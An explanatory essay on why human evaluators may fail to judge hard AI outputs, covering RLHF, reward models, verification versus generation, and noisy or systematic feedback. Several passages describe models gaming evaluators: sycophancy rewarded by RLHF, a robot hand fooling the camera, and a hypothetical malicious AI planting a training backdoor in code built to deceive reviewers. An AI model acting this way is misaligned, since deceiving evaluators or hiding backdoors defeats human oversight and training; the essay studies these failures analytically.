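# Limits of Human Evaluation on Difficult Tasks

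## The claim that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well

AI developers rely on human judgement to train and test their systems. An evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's output or behaviour, such as a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers or a programmer who reviews generated code. Some evaluators could do the task themselves, while others, called non-experts, lack the training to do it. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, believe that human judgement becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, and that training methods that depend on it will fail on the hardest tasks. This claim is often only a sentence or two of a longer argument, and it covers several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

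### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised its modern form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, but someone has to write the formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. If the task is for a robot to scramble an egg, the formula has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often yields behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help much if the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human one. A person can still watch two attempts and tell which went better.

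RLHF uses that ability to train models in three steps. Developers first collect judgements. In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, typically spending three to five seconds on a pair. With a chatbot, the evaluator usually compares two answers to the same request.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the human ratings. It gives each output a number r, and developers adjust it until the numbers reproduce the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues linked numbers to choices with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

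P(evaluator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Finally, developers train the policy, which is the model being trained to choose outputs or actions. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them in place of people, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and they repeat the whole cycle as the policy changes.

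Researchers use a reward model to save money on human evaluation. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. But the reward model learns to predict what evaluators approve, including what they approve by mistake.

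RLHF is most useful when evaluators can recognise good work but not produce it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, but did not need their expertise to do so, because they did not have to write a formula for a backflip or work out which forces to apply at which joint. If evaluators can produce the right answer, developers can train on demonstrations instead, but if they cannot even recognise it, RLHF has no useful feedback to train on. Evaluators' ability still matters despite newer methods, because developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to outside workers.

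### What the claim says

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, contains an early version of this concern. RLHF assumes that people can accurately evaluate what AI systems do. The three thought people were "pretty good at this" at the time, but expected more capable models to take on work that is much harder to evaluate, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

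A year later, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made the classic statement of this claim in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what can go wrong at each step of RLHF. One of their headings is "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well". Under it, they make the more exact claim that even with perfect information and extended time, people can still give poor feedback when an output is hard to evaluate.

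The survey classes a problem as tractable if better methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and as fundamental if developers could fully overcome it only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice can ease a fundamental problem but cannot fully solve it, so developers have to avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. (The paper reads "they could be fully addressed with RLHF" here, but the context clearly requires "could not".) Casper and colleagues describe the distinction as soft and mark several classifications as marginal. They class the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental and do not mark it as marginal.

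"Fundamental" here applies only to RLHF, and what people could judge under another training method remains an open question. A method in which people judge with help from AI systems might no longer count as RLHF but could still depend on human judgement. The three authors at OpenAI were already working on such methods in 2022.

The survey justifies the classification in three sentences in Appendix B. It argues that human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited, so people should not be expected to evaluate superhuman models properly on complex tasks, and that a solution would have to stop using human feedback in the way that RLHF does. The premise is obviously true, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. Spectators can tell whether a rocket reached orbit without knowing how to build one, so limited capacity does not make every judgment of a difficult task unreliable. Nor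 does it show by itself that human feedback fails beyond a fixed level of complexity.

The survey is also out of date as evidence. It includes no experiments on this point and relies on three papers from 2022, which cover errors in model-written summaries, security holes in code written with AI assistants, and questions that non-experts struggle to grade. Models now do much harder work, and evaluators have AI tools that were not available then. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand their models' outputs, and he called this doing alignment "on easy mode". He does not say when researchers will lose that ability, but he treats its loss as the hard, unsolved part of the problem.

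### Four causes of bad feedback

Casper and colleagues distinguish four limits of human feedback that people often conflate: evaluators may be careless, not see everything relevant, find the task difficult even with full information and ample time, or be misled.

Evaluators make careless mistakes when they are tired, bored or in a hurry. Many are paid a fixed sum per example, so they earn more by rushing, and some hand the work to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of collecting human judgements. Casper and colleagues class carelessness as tractable. They say that better working conditions and quality checks make such mistakes rarer, although nobody can eliminate them. Careless mistakes do not always cancel out. Evaluators who have to select text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive or empty answers. This error is systematic, meaning that evaluators tend to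 make it on the same kind of output, so collecting more judgements does not remove it.

Even careful evaluators can misjudge a task if they can't see everything that matters. Casper and colleagues cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike from that angle. If a good and a bad outcome look identical to the evaluator, no reward model can learn the difference from the evaluator's ratings, however many there are.

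In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated 257 clips of simulated robots on 21 tasks. On tasks in which a robot arm brings a tool to a person, the human ratings were higher than the benchmark's own scores. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. Casper and colleagues also call this problem tractable, since developers can give evaluators all the information that the policy has, although it may be hard to present in a form people can understand. Sometimes developers change the task instead. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues dropped the robot tasks' usual penalty for large torques because a viewer cannot see torque.

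An evaluator can be careful, have the complete output and plenty of time, and still be unable to tell whether the output is right. For example, a long proof contains everything needed to judge it, but someone who knows no mathematics cannot do so, and more information or higher pay would not help. Casper and colleagues call this difficulty fundamental. They extend it to cases where the evaluator could reach the right verdict in principle, but only through so much research that nobody would do it in practice.

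Evaluators can also be misled, and Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental too. RLHF rewards outputs that win approval, whether or not they deserve it, so training favours any trait that helps to win it. Those traits can include a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong, and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe or want to hear. The survey classes the problem as fundamental because nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, least of all when training pushes a model towards whatever outputs get approval. Evaluators can be misled on easy tasks too, though it is presumably easier to mislead them about things they cannot check.

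These causes overlap. Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has all the information but too little time or attention to use it is in effect working with only part of it. Still, the causes matter for interpreting the evidence. Hurried contractors may miss errors that they would catch with more time, so only mistakes by people with enough time, information and motivation bear on the fundamental claim. This is why Casper and colleagues stress that the people who overlooked errors in summaries had unlimited time to find them.

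### Kinds of feedback and kinds of task

The difficulty of judging a piece of work also depends on the kind of feedback the evaluator has to give. Coarse feedback is a verdict on the whole result, such as whether it succeeded or which of two results is better. A diner who sends back a bowl of soup gives this kind of feedback. Fine-grained feedback is a verdict on which steps, claims or lines are correct, as when a teacher works through a pupil's long division and circles the line with the mistake.

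Most RLHF uses coarse comparisons, partly because they are cheap to collect. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much feedback conveys and how cheaply developers can get it. A comparison is quick, but it does not show how much better the preferred output was. A numerical score does, but it takes more thought, and people use scales inconsistently. Corrections to the output convey even more, but they take a lot of effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. Casper and colleagues count this trade-off as fundamental too.

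A separate distinction is between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum between the two, following a November 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as adding up a restaurant bill, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as choosing the better of two wedding speeches, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

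Experts can disagree widely about fuzzy work even when the stakes are high. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-generated replies to invented mental health messages, using the same eight-factor rubric. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have almost nothing in common. It was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Through interviews, the researchers traced these differences to different clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist, for instance, prioritized safety, while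 another prioritized keeping the person engaged. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common such disagreement is, but the disagreement it found does not fit any of the four causes above, because it is not clear that any of the psychiatrists made a mistake.

A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which nearly everyone can do even though hardly anyone could write down the criteria. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, nonetheless calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check.

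A long mathematical proof is the opposite case. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, so the task is crisp. But checking the proof is fine-grained work, because one bad inference on page forty is enough to invalidate it, and a reader has to go line by line to find the error. The reader may then give a coarse verdict, such as "correct", but its reliability depends on that line-by-line check.

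Casper and colleagues wrote of "humans" and "difficult tasks" without defining either term. Before anyone can test whether people fail at evaluating difficult tasks, they have to specify who finds the tasks difficult and how detailed the evaluation must be. Some tasks are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for everyone else, and Bowkis and colleagues propose using such tasks for experiments, with the specialist's verdict as the answer key. Anthropic lists "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch" among the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry, so a specialist and a crowd worker could judge the same answer differently. The level of detail also matters, since seeing that a large program runs is much easier than finding all its flaws.

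## Judging a result without being able to produce it

A spectator who knows no engineering can see whether a rocket explodes at launch. Finding out whether it reached orbit takes longer, because nobody on the ground can follow it that far by eye, but the answer is usually public within about ten minutes of lift-off. People who had no part in the launch can also detect a satellite in orbit as it repeatedly passes overhead. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, radio amateurs in many countries picked up its signal.

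Judging a launch by its result gives coarse feedback on one of the hardest things engineers do, but that feedback is almost always right. Four features of a launch make this possible, and other tasks may lack one or more of them.

A layperson can see the result of a launch directly or read it from instruments. If a government launched a secret satellite that nobody else could track, spectators would have to take the government's word that the launch had succeeded. The robot hand that moved in front of the camera instead of grasping the object exploited the same inability to check the result. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators judge depth without having to learn any robotics.

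Judging work by its result is more useful when the result comes soon. The space probe Voyager 2 left Earth in 1977 and reached Neptune in 1989, so anyone who wanted to judge the mission by its pictures of Neptune had to wait twelve years. A judgment made after such a long wait may be reliable, but it comes too late to guide most decisions.

Laypeople and engineers use the same criterion to judge whether a rocket launch succeeded. They mean the same thing by "exploded", and a layperson can understand what it means to reach orbit without being able to calculate an orbit. They might disagree about whether the design was elegant or the programme was worth its cost, and then a layperson's opinion could not replace an engineer's.

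Finally, a failed launch is hard to pass off as a success. To fake an orbit, the launch team would have to fool every independent observer who looked for the satellite, which might well be harder than building a working rocket. By contrast, a pill without its active ingredient can look exactly like one that has it.

A spectator can tell whether a rocket reached orbit without any of the knowledge that went into building it. For the same reason, the spectator can judge only the result. That judgment gives the engineers little idea of what to fix after an explosion, and a rocket can reach orbit with a defect that destroys the next one.

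### Evaluation is easier than generation

Many alignment researchers think the rocket example is typical, and that judging work is generally easier than producing it. They usually phrase this as "evaluation is easier than generation" or "verification is easier than generation". Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, used this principle to argue that people could hand alignment research to AI systems and spend their own time evaluating the results.

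Computer science formalizes the difference between checking a solution and finding one. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If the classes do differ, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

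Leike also gives everyday examples. Football spectators can tell who won a match and usually who is playing well, although hardly any of them could play at that level. There would be little point in watching if they couldn't tell. Shoppers can compare two smartphones, even on fuzzy qualities such as how nice they are to hold, without being able to build either. Employers evaluate their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. If these evaluations were no better than chance, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped the evaluations would save money and outcompete the rest.

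These examples vary in strength. Spectator sports are a biased sample, because a game that audiences could not follow would not have become a spectator sport. The argument about employers shows only that their judgements beat chance, and Leike does not claim that companies get a perfect signal. He also gives a counterexample from consumer goods: nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, because buyers have no laboratory equipment to test them and can only judge by how they feel after taking them.

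Leike's only example with numbers is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about twelve hours on it. When two committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this "incredibly high", but much of it could be chance. If each committee picked a quarter of the papers at random, roughly the share the conference accepts, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviews clearly contain some signal, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. The reviewers were also specialists, so it doesn't show how well non-experts can judge papers.

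Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), is more specific about which tasks are easy to check. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
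- Scalable to verify: many solutions can be checked at once.
- Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, rather than only to sort them into right and wrong.

A rocket launch meets Wei's first and fourth conditions, objective truth and low noise, but not the others. Each attempt takes minutes to judge, but it takes months to prepare and costs a great deal of money, and knowing that two rockets exploded is not enough to rank one failure above the other. Wei's conditions describe what makes a task convenient for training, where a model may need feedback on many thousands of attempts. A person judging one finished result does not need speed, scale or ranking. Objective truth and low noise matter in both cases, because without them the verdict may be wrong.

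Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check a solution without reading the code. An expert still has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and non-experts can then use them as often as they like. A rocket launch is also easy to judge largely because other people did this kind of work, such as building the tracking equipment.

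### Learning from comparisons

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before 2017, but on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that judgements from people without special training could teach a modern reinforcement learning system complex behaviour. They tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each came with a numerical score, which the researchers hid from the system but used to measure its performance. They also removed subtler clues, such as the rule in the standard versions of some robot tasks that an attempt ends when the robot falls over, from which the system could learn that falling is bad.

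Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm did most of the judging, but one of the authors judged two of the robot tasks because time was short. For each pair of clips, the evaluator could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which capped the reward model's predicted probability at 95% even for an obvious preference.

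The researchers compared three ways of training. One used the contractors' answers, another used answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher hidden score, and the third was ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the score. The program is a useful control because it never makes mistakes, so if training went badly with its answers, human error could not be the reason.

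On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, a human answer ranged from half as useful as one of the program's to equally useful. People did better than the program on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this proved more useful than the official score's bonus for staying upright.

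Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Training on human answers usually worked as well as training on the same number of the program's answers, or slightly worse. In Breakout and Space Invaders, training on the program's answers improved play a lot but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, so something other than human error caused that gap. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the hidden score. A player scores by overtaking other cars, which a system acting at random rarely does, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

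The clearest failure was Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. With human feedback, the system never learned to beat the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. Anyone could have read the final score off the screen, so if that explanation is right, the contractors struggled because they saw only one or two seconds at a time. Judging a clip, which covers more than a single move but less than the whole game, can be harder than judging the result.

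People will want to use this method where no score exists, so the researchers tested it on a backflip, which OpenAI describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". They also spent two hours writing a formula to score the backflip. The robot trained with that formula did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

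These experiments are limited as evidence about human judgement. The researchers ran each experiment with human feedback only once but averaged the others over three or five runs, so small differences between people and the program mean little. The researchers themselves judged the backflip and the other new behaviours. All the tasks had results that people could see and understand within seconds. The experiments show that non-experts can guide training when the conditions of the rocket launch hold, and the Q*bert result suggests what happens when one of those conditions weakens.

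Such judgements can also be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work and would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### Scoring work that is better than human work

Evaluators can sometimes judge results they could not have produced, so coarse feedback can keep working after AI systems overtake people. Chess is an example. Leike (2023) observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that nobody has to understand a player's strategy to see who won. A beginner can verify a checkmate by confirming that the king is under attack and that no legal move saves it. This is just as easy when both players are computer programs that could beat the world champion. Developers have therefore been able to train chess programs far beyond human skill by rewarding them for winning.

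Feedback on the result of a chess game depends only on the rules, but if people had to approve each move, their feedback would be limited by their understanding of chess. Leike (2022) concedes that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult. Even a strong player might mark down a brilliant sacrifice whose purpose only becomes clear ten moves later.

Forecasting works in a similar way, although the rules have to be more elaborate because a forecast is usually a probability. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is not simply wrong if the day stays dry. Contests solve this with scoring formulas, the simplest of which is the Brier score:

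penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% earns a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. One day's penalty is mostly luck, but the average over many questions is informative. Suppose that the true chance of rain is q. The average penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% averages a penalty of 0.21, while one who claims certainty to look more impressive averages 0.30. This makes it hard to look like a good forecaster over many questions without being one. Anyone who can look up what happened and do some arithmetic can apply the formula, even if they know nothing about the subject or the forecaster's reasoning.

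The same formula works for forecasters of any skill. If an AI system made better forecasts than every human expert, its average penalty over enough questions would be lower than theirs, and anyone could check that once the answers were known.

Forecasting contests, however, depend on organisers choosing questions that will have a clear answer within a reasonable time and writing down in advance what will count as that answer. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2060 because the outcome is not known, and smarter evaluators would not shorten the wait.

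### When checking is harder than making

The principle has exceptions, and Leike lists several. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a string of apparently random data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In both cases the person who made the object knows something that the evaluator can't recover from looking at it. At Leike's 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. Cryptographers designed them that way, so people can sometimes choose a kind of signature that is easier to check.

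Wei also gives more ordinary examples of results that are no easier to check than to produce. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them up. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, because its quality depends on many separate claims, and a claim that took seconds to make up may take an hour to refute. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years, because the results come so late.

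Code is an especially important case because programmers normally judge it by running it. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. An evaluator who suspects that an AI system has hidden something harmful in a program can't safely run it and has to read it instead. This makes the code harder to evaluate but no easier to write. Leike thinks it could then be easier to write the program again from scratch than to find the hidden flaw.

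Checking a result can be harder than producing one, for mathematical reasons. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, even though examples are easy to write. The belief that P and NP differ is not evidence of how many real tasks have solutions that are quick to check, because NP contains only problems that do.

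Still, an evaluator rarely has to judge arbitrary programs. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a simpler one. Christiano made this argument in 2022 with the example of building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches is very hard to judge, but the evaluator can ask for a taller one. This approach works as long as clear cases exist and the evaluator can tell which cases are unclear, so it doesn't help with a faulty program that looks obviously correct.

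Such programs are most likely when someone is trying to deceive the evaluator. Leike accepts that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. One of his hypothetical examples is a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden way of triggering bad behaviour, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who has never heard of this trick may read every line and still approve the code. The evaluator has to search everywhere for a flaw that the attacker needs to hide in only one place. Deception removes the last of the four features of a rocket launch, because the work can look successful without being so.

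### The refrigerator dispute

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in the LessWrong post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that exceptions like these are the norm. He considers the things around his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth thinks people who delegate alignment research to AI will have the same problem, since they won't know what to pay attention to.

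In the discussion below the post, he asks a harder question, which is which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He could not write a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof, he could not check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

Several readers objected that the refrigerator example addresses the wrong claim. One, who broadly shares Christiano's view, distinguished the claim that verification is *easier than generation* from the claim that verification is *easy*. Undetected faults in a refrigerator show that verification is not easy. They would show that it is no easier than generation only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. Another reader said he can tell that a chair is comfortable,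 a bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder works, though he could make none of them. A third argued that the question about the best refrigerator is hard because nobody has defined it, so comparisons with problems in computer science do not apply.

Christiano did not reply to the post, but a reader who defended him denied that he thinks verification is generally easy. Christiano and Wentworth had already argued about the principle in 2022. Christiano said then that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. His examples included recognising a good computer science paper and testing whether a new computer chip works. He attached conditions to some of these claims. He thought checking software is easier than writing it if the evaluator can use the software, get a clear explanation of how it works and have the author write good tests. He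 answered the worry about deception by saying that someone who tries as hard as possible to make hardware that people will *think* is useful will typically end up making something useful. A convincing fake is possible but seems much harder to make, for the same reason that a launch team would struggle to fake an orbit.

Christiano's side has the stronger argument about the principle as stated, since nearly everyone relies on products that they can judge to some extent but could not make. But for training and testing AI, the second claim matters more than the first. A verdict can take a hundredth of the effort of the work and still be wrong, and a reward model will learn the mistake. A buyer can easily tell whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, and can measure its electricity use with a meter, but no one can tell on the day of purchase whether it will last fifteen years. Whether people can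 evaluate a refrigerator therefore depends on which of these properties they have to judge.

In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers build an expensive product that gets only one launch and works only if all of them do their jobs correctly. When it fails, everyone can see that it failed, but the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether that part was sound. Finding out would be a large and expensive project of its own.

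Wentworth argues that his worry about AI holds even if only one property is hard to check, as long as people's survival depends on it, and he names strategic deception as a candidate. One reader replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect, and that developers who find the simpler forms can learn from them and change how they train their models. Wentworth still sees a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, although he does not expect it to work in the typical case.

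## What a learner can extract from coarse and noisy verdicts

A verdict on a finished result can be perfectly reliable and still give the learner, meaning the system in training, very little to go on. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the learner succeeds with probability p, a verdict of "success" or "failure" carries on average

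H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is one half and less for any other p. A learner that succeeds once in a hundred tries gets about 0.08 bits per verdict, because the verdict is nearly always "failure" and the learner could have guessed as much.

A learner sometimes needs only a little information from human verdicts. People taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which carried at most 900 bits, about as much as 113 characters of plain text. The robot learned to move by practising, and it needed people only to pick out the right movement from those it tried.

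Learning from a single verdict is harder when the task is long. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step goes right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The learner succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). When it fails, the verdict shows that at least one step went wrong, but more than a million combinations of right and wrong steps lead to that same verdict.

The learner can still make progress by trying many times and comparing success rates. Suppose a better method for one step raises that step's success rate from 90% to 95%, and the whole task's from 12.2% to 12.8%. To detect the difference in whole-task success at two standard errors, the learner needs about 19,000 attempts with each method. If someone judged the step itself, about 220 attempts with each would be enough.

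If success is too rare, the learner may never begin to improve. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small language model had to sort words into categories and earned a reward only for an exact match. Its average reward was still close to zero after 100,000 attempts. With a graded reward for answers close in meaning to the correct one, the model improved steadily.

### Random errors

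Evaluators also make mistakes. Training survives random errors best, because they have nothing to do with the content of the output. Suppose that chance flips a fraction η of all yes-or-no verdicts, and that an output would win approval with probability r if there were no flips. Its expected reward is then

(1 − η)r + η(1 − r) = η + (1 − 2η)r

Flipping verdicts with probability η multiplies the difference between two outputs' approval rates by 1 − 2η. As long as η is below one half, this factor is positive, so the better output still gets approved more often on average. At η = 0.4, two outputs that deserve approval 60% and 40% of the time get it 52% and 48% of the time. At one half the difference disappears, and above one half the worse output gets approved more often.

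The number of verdicts the learner needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so random flips, which shrink the gap, multiply that number by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)². That is about 1.6 times as much data at η = 0.1, 4 times at 0.25, and 25 times at 0.4.

Random errors in the verdicts do more harm when correct outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are correct and 10% of verdicts are flipped at random, evaluators approve 10.8% of outputs, and more than nine in ten of those are wrong. A correct output is still nine times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so the feedback points in the right direction, but a learner that simply copied approved outputs would mostly copy mistakes.

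Real evaluators may reject right answers at one rate and approve wrong ones at another. A wrong output that an evaluator approves is called a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens with unequal rates. They studied a common form of training in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that scored above the group's average. In their equations, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

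J = P(approval if right) − P(approval if wrong)

Let J be the share of right answers an evaluator approves minus the share of wrong answers they approve. A model trained on the evaluator's verdicts improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets steadily worse if it is negative. An evaluator who approves 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a J of 0.2, so the model still improves, but slowly. Rad and colleagues tested this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

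Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their equations assume unlimited training, though. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and between 14.6 and 16.0 when J was 0.3. It did worse when more of the errors were false positives.

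Some models tolerate a surprising amount of noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so training favoured wrong answers to them. The model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30%. The simple formula predicts only slower learning, so it is a poor guide to how much noise a particular model can take.

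### Systematic errors and majority votes

If errors are random, developers can also reduce them by asking several people and taking the majority verdict. Suppose eleven evaluators are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake makes a mistake by another no more likely. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

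If each is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.37, so the majority does worse than a single evaluator. More evaluators widen the difference:

| Evaluators | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Evaluators who know nothing about a yes-or-no question can still be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. If evaluators do worse than that, something about the output must be leading them to the wrong verdict, such as a fluent explanation of a false claim. Because this error is systematic, asking more people makes the wrong verdict more certain.

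Taking a majority vote can raise evaluators' average accuracy while lowering it on the outputs most of them misjudge. Suppose evaluators judge independently and are right 90% of the time on four outputs out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where the mistake looks convincing. Each evaluator is right 78% of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right about 82% of the time overall, but on the convincing mistakes its accuracy is 8%, down from 30% for a single evaluator.

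The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose the eleven evaluators all give the same verdict on half of all outputs, because they had the same training or asked the same chatbot, and this shared verdict is right 60% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently. Their majority is then right 68% of the time overall instead of 75%, and adding evaluators cannot raise it above 80%.

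Judges' errors can overlap a great deal in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined verdicts of nine leading AI models were worth about two independent votes. That figure may not hold for people, but people who follow the same guidelines and see the same misleading output are hardly independent either.

### Choosing whom to ask

A majority vote treats every evaluator alike. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that nearly all deployed RLHF systems do the same by assuming a single human teacher with a fixed error rate, even though several of the papers that made this assumption found that annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of judgements.

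Researchers can relax the assumption by adding a reliability parameter β for each teacher to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option. The formula also makes mistakes more common when the options are close in value. Those mistakes are fairly harmless because the chosen output is almost as good as the better one.

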